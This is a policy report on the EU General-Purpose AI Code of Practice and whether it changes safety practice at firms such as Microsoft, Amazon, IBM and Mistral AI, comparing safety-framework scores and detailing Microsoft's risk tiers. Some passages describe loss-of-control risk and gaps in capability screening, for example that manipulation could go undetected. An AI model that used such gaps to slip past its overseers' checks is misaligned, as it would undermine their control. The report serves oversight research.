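# The effect of the EU General-Purpose AI Code on signatories without mature safety frameworks

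## The Code, the firms that signed it and the question about them

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large, versatile AI models. Independent experts drafted it over about ten months, in consultation with the developers, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, by following it. One of the Code's three chapters, Safety and Security, deals with severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Companies that fall under this chapter must write down a process for managing such risks, send it to the regulator and follow it.

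Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (the leading labs) already had safety frameworks when they signed the Code. A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, the French developer Mistral AI and the German developer Aleph Alpha signed with policies that were thin, recent or missing. The Code may well have changed these firms no more than it changed the leading labs, even though they started with weaker policies. Much depends on which companies the Code's demanding parts apply to.

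### Two tiers of duty

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test, under which a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and their number is the usual measure of the computation used to train a model. A model that does only one thing, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the definition, however much computation its training took.

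Every provider of such a model, meaning the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, must keep technical documentation for the regulator and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover these duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes measures including a standard documentation form, ten years of record-keeping and web crawlers that respect a site's request not to be copied. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. None of these duties requires a provider to test whether its model could help someone do serious harm, such as helping an amateur make nerve gas.

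The Act requires that kind of testing for its strictest class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models). Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) names GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in the class.

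Outsiders can often estimate where a model stands, because for large language models of the ordinary dense kind, in which every parameter works on every piece of text, a simple approximation holds:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute a prediction and about four more to compute the correction, which gives the factor of six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Two trillion more tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over it. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so honest estimates for a model this close to the threshold could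 fall on either side.

Providers must count the computation used for later fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data, but not the computation used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one (distillation). A firm can therefore sell a fairly capable small model and stay in the lower tier.

The threshold creates only a presumption. A provider that expects to cross it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of evidence, and pointing to safeguards does not help, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that somebody has to manage. But the Commission expects the bar for "most advanced" to rise over time and will consider how far a model exceeds 10^25, so a company just over the threshold probably has a better case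 each year. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

### The ten commitments

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. Commitment 1 is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework. In it, the company must describe when it will run quick tests during development, which risk tiers it distinguishes and what safeguards it would need at each. It must state when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must also state who in the company is responsible for what, whether outsiders such as governments influence release decisions, and how it will revise the document.

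The deadlines are short. A company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. At least once a year after release, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it.

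Commitments 2 to 4 make up a cycle that the provider must complete before it puts a model on the market. Commitment 2 is to identify risks. The company considers a broad range of possible harms to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and must in any case include four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model might lower the barrier to an attack or worsen its effects;
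- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The fixed list of risks was a real change. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given a month after the Code's publication, Campos (2025) said companies had until then been "cherry picking", with some testing for persuasion and others for cyberattacks. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, could think of no lab except perhaps Google DeepMind that covered all the usual risks. Signatories must also write scenarios of how each risk could come about, which he thought almost no company had done in public.

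Under Commitment 3, the provider analyses each risk by running state-of-the-art tests, modelling how the AI model could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a verbal score such as "moderate". The provider continues monitoring after release, and to support this it must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

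Commitment 4 covers the company's decision whether to proceed with a model. The company must have defined measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These tiers resemble the capability thresholds in earlier safety frameworks, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The company applies the tiers with a safety margin and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself. CSET argues that setting these criteria in advance provides protection because the company cannot then loosen them just before a launch. That seems slightly too strong, because a signatory may revise its framework at any time if it records how and why.

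Commitment 5 requires safety measures, such as filtering a model's outputs or training it to refuse certain requests, to withstand attempts to get around them. Commitment 6 requires security measures that protect the model's parameters from theft, at a minimum by insiders and non-state attackers. Samwald and colleagues picture the latter as roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download. This exemption favours firms behind the frontier.

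Commitment 7 requires a company to send the AI Office a Model Report, which covers a single model, by the time that model goes on the market. The report contains a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, a description of the safeguards, and all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

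Outside evaluators must also test the model, and the Model Report includes any reports they have written. A provider may go ahead without them in two cases. The first is if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The second is if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and raises no materially different risk scenario. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through the full process itself, and the provider must know it well. A provider's own older models qualify most easily, and a rival's closed model rarely qualifies. Campos gave the example of a lab that shows its largest model is safe and then has little left to do for its two smaller ones.

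Commitment 8 assigns responsibility for risk inside the company. Somebody, typically a board committee, must oversee risk management. The executives who run research or products own the risks. Another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors their work, and an audit function checks whether the whole arrangement is adequate. Campos thought this the biggest change from existing practice. More than a year later, the European Commission evidently believed that providers still needed help with it. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, offers a legal reading of the commitment and a detailed checklist for the four roles.

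Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

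Under Commitment 10, companies keep detailed records and, in some cases, publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports. They must publish only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and not at all for a model that is similarly safe or safer. CSET criticised this as a serious limit on public scrutiny. It also makes it harder to find out what the Code has changed, since a company can comply in full and show the public very little.

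### Smaller firms and older models

The chapter has lighter requirements for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown that category. They may put less detail into their Model Reports and may ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. One board member can replace an oversight committee, and periodic review by the board can replace a separate audit function. A small firm with a systemic-risk model still needs a framework, tests for the four specified risks and a decision on whether the risks are acceptable. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also extended the AI Act's existing exemptions for small and medium-sized firms to small mid-caps. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM are far too large to qualify for the Code's allowances or the Act's exemptions.

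Timing matters more than size for several of these firms. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. However, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, and the later date applies throughout that model's life. A company that keeps improving an old base model can therefore release updates through 2026 without yet having to comply, but a company that trains a new base model has to comply already.

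The Commission has also promised "particular consideration" to any provider that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025. These providers often lack a mature safety framework. A missing document in late 2026 may therefore mean that a firm is ignoring the Code, that its model falls below the threshold, or that its deadline has not arrived.

### Who signed, and what they gain

Kroet reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025 in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

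In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September its web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21. Eight small organisations had gone and one had joined, but all the large developers stayed. Besides the companies already mentioned, the September list includes Anthropic, the Canadian developer Cohere, the German image-model company Black Forest Labs, and the business-software firms ServiceNow and WRITER.

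Signing brings mostly procedural benefits. The European Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code. Non-signatories must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and may face more requests for information and access to their models. The Commission may also count adherence to the Code in a company's favour when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These benefits became more tangible when the AI Office sent providers its first formal questions, on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

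CSET overstated the main benefit by calling it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a signatory complies with the law. Under the Commission's guidelines, only harmonised technical standards, which are eventually to replace the Code, carry that presumption, and according to the chapter's text, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

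One reason to expect the largest changes at the least prepared firms is that the Code sets one standard for every provider of a systemic-risk model. A company that starts with nothing must change more to meet it than one that already tests its models and has a policy for acting on the results. CSET supports part of this argument, calling the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. Campos hoped that the Code would "push the floor" for companies that were doing little.

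A little arithmetic brings out what this reasoning takes for granted. Let S be the level of the standard and P a firm's practice before it signed. Let B be the share of the standard that applies to the firm, and C the share of the gap that the firm actually closes. Then, roughly,

change ≈ B × C × (S − P)

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but they help to separate the arguments. There are good reasons to doubt that B and C are the same for every firm. If they were, the firm with the lowest P would change most.

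B may be zero. The European Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". A firm whose models all stay below 10^25 FLOP can sign the whole Code and take on duties about documentation and copyright but none about weapons or loss of control. The guidelines allow such a firm to adopt the safety commitments voluntarily, but it gains little legally by doing so. If IBM or Aleph Alpha turns out to have changed nothing, the reason may be that the chapter does not apply to it, which would make the result weak evidence about the chapter's strength.

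C may be lowest where the gap is widest. Campos held roughly this view. He expected the Code to raise both floor and ceiling but was "more excited for it pushing the ceiling than the floor", because he thought the worst performers would do the minimum they could get away with and the EU alone would struggle to make them do more. To illustrate with invented numbers, a laggard that closes 30% of a gap of 8 improves by 2.4, while a leader that closes 90% of a gap of 3 improves by 2.7. Campos made this forecast in August 2025, before the AI Office could enforce anything, so it is a reason to look closely at the leading labs but not yet evidence of what happened there.

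The leading labs may also have had a larger gap than their reputation suggests. According to Campos, no company was systematic in every area, and even the better ones published no estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. The leading labs also release more models, and each new flagship needs its own tests, Model Report and updates, though I would not put much weight on the number of models alone.

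The exemption for similarly safe models removes much of a provider's work on its smaller releases, and the provider may reuse earlier assessments that still apply. A newcomer still has to create its first framework, testing team and lines of responsibility.

The remaining objection is that writing a framework may not count as change, since a company can write an excellent one and go on releasing models exactly as before. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which researchers including Stuart Russell also signed. The letter's signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check. Campos recalled that after companies made safety pledges to the White House in 2023, they set up addresses for reporting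 vulnerabilities, but when somebody later tested these, almost none of the companies fixed the problems reported to them.

A new framework is therefore weaker evidence than a new test, which is weaker evidence than a release that a company delayed or restricted because of a test result. Even a clear change after July 2025 may be partly due to the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, or to newer US state laws. However, Campos reported that company representatives ranked the Code well above such voluntary pledges. Outsiders can compare frameworks and test reports published before and after signing, but companies send the full frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office and publish only what they choose or need to.

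## How developed each firm's safety policy was before the Code

*Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the simplest record of what each firm had in July 2025, before the Code. It is a running list of the companies that joined the Seoul commitments, kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Twelve of them have published a safety framework, including Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the three leading labs. Six have not, including Mistral AI. IBM summarised how it already governs AI but published no framework for severe risks. Aleph Alpha never joined the Seoul commitments, so METR has no entry for it.

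All twelve companies had published at least a draft framework before the Code appeared. METR (2025) compared the twelve frameworks in March 2025, when xAI's was still a draft. Several had come out in February, the deadline set in the Seoul commitments. METR again counted twelve in December 2025, so no company joined the public list in the Code's first five months. The count could miss new frameworks, because signatories do not always have to publish the ones they send to the AI Office.

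The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also checks the frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights (the model's parameters) and conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have all nine. Amazon's lacks only conditions for halting development. Cohere's has four of the nine and does not include capability thresholds.

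Microsoft and Amazon cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can do AI research by itself, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Among these firms, only Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation, a risk the Code requires signatories to cover. Cohere's framework instead covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

On this checklist Microsoft already had a mature policy. But a checklist gives a vague sentence the same credit as three pages of procedure.

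### Scores for the written policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the twelve documents in much more detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues wrote it at SaferAI, which Campos founded, and took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They meant the standard to be aspirational, so low scores are unsurprising.

They applied 65 weighted criteria to each framework. A company got 0% on a criterion if its document did not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Increasingly complete treatment earned 75%, 90% or 100%. Firm promises, such as "we will", scored higher than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

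The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification is about how a company finds the dangers it should worry about, including unfamiliar ones. Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model has crossed a limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring. Risk governance covers who decides, who may challenge the decision and who audits the process. The four count equally, so a company's overall score is their plain average. For Microsoft:

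(7 + 13 + 28 + 25) / 4 = 73 / 4 = 18.25

This rounds to 18%. The scores for the firms that matter here are as follows.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
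| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all peers | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that adopts the best of the twelve firms' provisions on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because older industries have already worked out how to run risk committees and internal audits, whereas nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

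The scores do not divide neatly between leading labs and the rest, because Google DeepMind scored 13 points below OpenAI and only two above Microsoft and Amazon. Stelling and colleagues point to its hedged wording, for instance that safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary". Without the governance dimension, Google DeepMind averages 23% on the other three, compared with 16% for Microsoft and 17% for Amazon. Its overall score is therefore close to Microsoft's in good part because it wrote little about decision-making and oversight.

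A two-point difference is also too small to rely on. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points (25/65) to the overall score. Six such changes in judgment would close the gap between Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind's 20% is also not strictly a score from before the Code. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with covering harmful manipulation, which it added to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code. The earlier version might have scored slightly lower.

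The larger limitation is that the scores rate what firms promise, which can differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful internal procedures but a short public document would score badly. The criteria also give credit for having a process, whatever its quality, so a firm can earn a good mark for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no model reaches it until too late.

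### Rankings that look beyond the document

The gap between Google DeepMind and Microsoft is much wider in rankings that assess what companies do as well as what they write. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers model testing, safety research, security and the sharing of information about risks. On 13 July 2025, three days after the Code appeared, Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17% and Microsoft 3%. Microsoft scored 1% on risk assessment, the most heavily weighted category. About two of its three points came from its support for safety research.

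In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced the scorecard, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. But a sevenfold difference between Google DeepMind and Microsoft could still reflect a real gap even if the scores were quite inaccurate.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on the American school scale. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* came out in the same month as the Code. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Only these three of the seven graded companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with bioterrorism. FLI did not grade Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere or Mistral AI, so the index compares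 the leading labs with xAI and Meta but not with most of the firms discussed here.

### What the firms did about an earlier promise

The White House commitments of 2023 allow a wider comparison, because IBM and Cohere also made them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers or reports its safety evaluations. They scored 16 companies on public evidence up to 31 December 2024, giving a point only when a company's own documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76% of them before discussion, so the scores depend partly on judgment.

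OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon (67%), IBM (53%) and Cohere (43%). The average was 53%. Again, Microsoft was not far behind the leading labs. A small group stood out only on more demanding indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only they had agreements to share information with the US government's AI safety institute. The weaker firms' scores may be too high. IBM and Cohere both got full marks for watermarking, but Wang and colleagues also gave full marks there to companies that make no audio or image models.

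| Company | Elements present, of nine (METR) | Written framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Wider practice (AI Lab Watch) | Wider practice, July 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 27% | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 17% | C | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 21% | C- | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 3% | not graded | 73% |
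| Amazon | 8 | 18% | not graded | not graded | 67% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | not graded | not graded | 43% |
| IBM | no framework | no framework | not graded | not graded | 53% |
| Mistral AI | no framework | no framework | not graded | not graded | not a signatory |

The results on protecting model weights show how a score can change when practice probably has not. Wang and colleagues used three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme against insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, Google and Amazon each met one, and the other 11 of the 16 companies, including IBM and Cohere, met none. The average score was 17%.

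A few weeks after the cut-off date for that study, Amazon published its framework, with nearly three pages on security. Stelling and colleagues gave it 74% for its containment measures, which protect a model from theft. This was the highest score of any company, ahead of Microsoft with 49% and Anthropic and OpenAI with 40% each. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it probably wrote down security measures it already had rather than building them all in those few weeks.

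IBM shows even more clearly why firms' maturity should not be measured on a single scale. It had no framework for severe risks, but according to AIgazine it scored 95 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, including training data. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Mistral AI 18. IBM already produces the kind of documentation that the Code's transparency chapter requires, but it has never published what the safety chapter requires. If only the transparency chapter binds IBM, it may have had less to change than OpenAI did.

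### Room to improve

To quantify the hypothesis that the least prepared firms changed most, this report takes 54%, the best practice of all peers, as a stand-in for the Code's standard. By that measure, Anthropic had 20 points to gain, OpenAI 21, Google DeepMind 34, Microsoft and Amazon 36 each, and Cohere 46. If every firm closed half its gap, Microsoft would gain 18 points and Google DeepMind 17, a difference too small to detect. Anthropic would have to close 90% of its gap to gain as much as Microsoft. On paper, the comparison that matters is therefore between Microsoft and Amazon on one side and Anthropic and OpenAI on the other. Google DeepMind resembles Microsoft and Amazon in its policy document but the leading labs in its testing.

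These scores are a rough proxy for compliance with the Code. Stelling and colleagues say their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but they did not match each criterion to a provision, and a company could presumably comply with the Code and still score well below 100%.

The Seoul commitments were an earlier test of whether firms with more room to improve do improve more. In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university research centre, scored company safety policies and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. Only Anthropic had by then published a policy for scaling up its models responsibly. The companies that promised a framework in May 2024 without already having one had the most room to improve. Microsoft and Amazon each produced a framework that scored 18%, Cohere produced one that scored 8%, and Mistral AI still had none.

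*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that a majority of the 16 original signatories had not kept every part of the promise by February 2025. Firms that started with weak policies evidently had more room to improve, but they also include the firms that care least about safety. Improvement is therefore likely to vary more among unprepared firms than among the leading labs, though it may not be larger on average.

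Newer grades from FLI are consistent with this. Among the leading labs, the one with the lowest overall score in FLI's July 2025 report had gained the most by its July 2026 report. Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01 on a scale with a maximum of 4.3, OpenAI from 2.10 to 2.28, and Anthropic from 2.64 to 2.66.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI made all of that gain in the first half of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), from December, already gave them scores of 2.08 and 2.31, and both scores fell slightly afterwards.

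The pattern does not hold outside that group. xAI, which signed the safety chapter, fell from 1.23 to 0.65, while Meta, which refused to sign the Code, rose from 1.06 to 1.32. Two companies are weak evidence, and part of xAI's fall may come from indicators on safety incidents and military use that FLI added in 2026. Still, if signing alone raised the weakest firms' scores, one would expect the opposite result.

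The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also grades safety frameworks separately, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Mistral AI, included for the first time, got an F because it still had no public framework. Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Cohere remained ungraded. FLI's panel used SaferAI's indicators but made its own judgments on newer documents. It ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues had Meta one point ahead. SaferAI also updated its own ranking in July 2026, but the older scores are a better starting point because they mostly describe documents written before the Code or within weeks of it.

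The leading labs also had more commitments to weaken. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports FLI's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. A firm that never made such a pledge cannot be found to have weakened it, so if Microsoft or Amazon narrow the gap, part of the change could come from the leading labs weakening their own commitments.

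Finally, low-scoring firms would appear to catch up somewhat even if their safety practices had not improved. A firm at 0% on a criterion can reach 10% by mentioning the subject and 25% by adding a little detail, both of which it can copy from a competitor's published framework. Moving from 75% to 90% requires a nearly complete procedure. Every score also contains some error, so the lowest-ranked firms will include some whose scores were too low by chance, and those scores tend to rise at the next measurement.

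### Evidence of real change

A higher overall score at Microsoft or Amazon would therefore be weak evidence that the Code changed anything there. Better evidence would come from individual items for which the starting point is known and the Code has a specific requirement.

For example, the firms' policies differed on internal audit, which the Code requires of large firms. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 50% on this criterion, the highest score of any company, because its framework already mentioned independent internal audit but did not make clear what the auditors would examine. Anthropic scored 25%, Google DeepMind 10%, and OpenAI, Amazon and Cohere 0%. Naming an auditor for AI risk would therefore be a new step for Amazon, while for Microsoft it would mostly clarify an existing arrangement.

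In July 2025 none of these firms covered harmful manipulation in a published framework, so a new manipulation test at Amazon or OpenAI would be hard to explain as the continuation of an existing programme. A new promise to let external testers report their findings without interference would also be hard to explain that way, because none of the twelve companies made one in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read. Even the firms with the most developed policies therefore had room to improve.

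The strongest way to judge whether the Code changed a company's testing is to compare two of its successive models, one released before the Code applied and one after. The points to compare are which risks the company tested, how hard it tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders took part. A longer report on the newer model is not enough to show that testing changed, because the company may only have published results it used to keep private, as Amazon appears to have done with its security measures.

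The best evidence is a release that a company delayed or restricted because of a test result. Such cases will be rare even at conscientious firms if they are behind the frontier, because their models may never come near a threshold. The lack of one is therefore only weak evidence against Amazon's or Mistral AI's policies. It would be stronger evidence against those of Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models are among the most capable.

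Changes also have to last, and a promise that appears in one version of a policy may be gone from the next. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic went from version 2.2 of its policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored, through version 3.0 to version 3.4 in little more than a year. Because policies can change this quickly, a comparison needs the date and version of both texts.

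## Microsoft: a safety framework rewritten after the Code

Microsoft published a safety framework five months before the Code and a revised one seven months after it, so outsiders can compare its promises line by line. SaferAI's researchers scored the first, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025), at 18%. The February 2026 version covers more risks and more models but loosens several promises. It is harder to tell whether the company now behaves differently. MAI-Thinking-1, the main reasoning model that Microsoft trained itself in 2026, is probably slightly too small for the Code's safety chapter to apply.

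### From benchmark to release decision

The framework applies to the most capable models that Microsoft trains and to some that it adapts from other developers. In the 2026 version, Microsoft tracks five dangerous abilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

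Microsoft first screens a model with what it calls a leading indicator assessment, a set of benchmarks for six broad abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, work with long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. A model that is weak at all of these is unlikely to be much help to somebody building a weapon, so Microsoft can save its expensive expert tests for strong models. But the six abilities don't include persuasion or deception, so a model might become good at manipulating people without standing out in this screening.

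Microsoft uses a benchmark for screening only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, because a test that every strong model passes cannot reveal a jump in ability. Few benchmarks stay that hard for long. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft's model-building division, Microsoft AI, compares models on eight public benchmarks for mathematics, science and coding. By June 2026 the best listed model scored above 70% on seven of them, so only SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks, would still have qualified.

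Microsoft screens models during pre-training (the first phase, in which a model learns from large amounts of text), after pre-training, after the further training that makes the model a usable product, and before release. It then repeats the screening at least every six months. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper capability assessment, in which testers look for the dangerous abilities themselves. They try to draw out the model's full abilities, for instance by fine-tuning it for the task or connecting it to tools, and they assume an attacker with realistic resources.

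Microsoft may also consider how much the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, including from models anyone can download. This is sensible for a single release, but it means the same model can look less risky a year later just because competitors have released something similar.

The assessment ends in a rating for each tracked ability. Microsoft has defined the levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy as follows.

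| Level | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not answer, or gives only public information | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple phishing or spoofing for a low-skilled attacker | Completes software jobs of a few hours but needs people to fix complex errors |
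| High | Gives an expert meaningful help with a novel threat, or a person with a science education meaningful help with a known one | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Completes general tasks worth several days of human work, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or lets experts defeat hardened targets | Automates all of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost |

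These capability thresholds contain few numbers. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science of testing is young, but two honest assessors could easily disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help. It is also odd that a model can qualify for the lowest weapons level by refusing to answer, since Microsoft assigns this initial rating before it adds safeguards.

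Microsoft can release models with low or medium ratings under ordinary safeguards. If a model has a high or critical rating, Microsoft adds stronger protection against theft of its parameters and measures such as refusal training, monitoring for abuse and release to trusted users first. It then rates the model again and releases it only if every rating has fallen to low or medium. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

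The executives who run Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the ratings from before and after the safeguards and a written recommendation, in which staff must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that customers can use the model safely. The executives must also judge whether those staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

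### What Microsoft added and what it took out

Microsoft had most of this procedure in place in February 2025. The table shows where the two versions differ in substance.

| Provision | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Search for new risks | Ongoing study, no methods named | Open-ended red teaming, horizon scanning, talks with outside experts, literature reviews, incident monitoring |
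| Risk modelling | Not mentioned | Required for each tracked risk |
| Models that Microsoft screens | Models that it optimises for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training | Any model covered by the frontier requirements of laws such as the AI Act |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate rule | Screened if fine-tuning used more than a third of the base model's computation |
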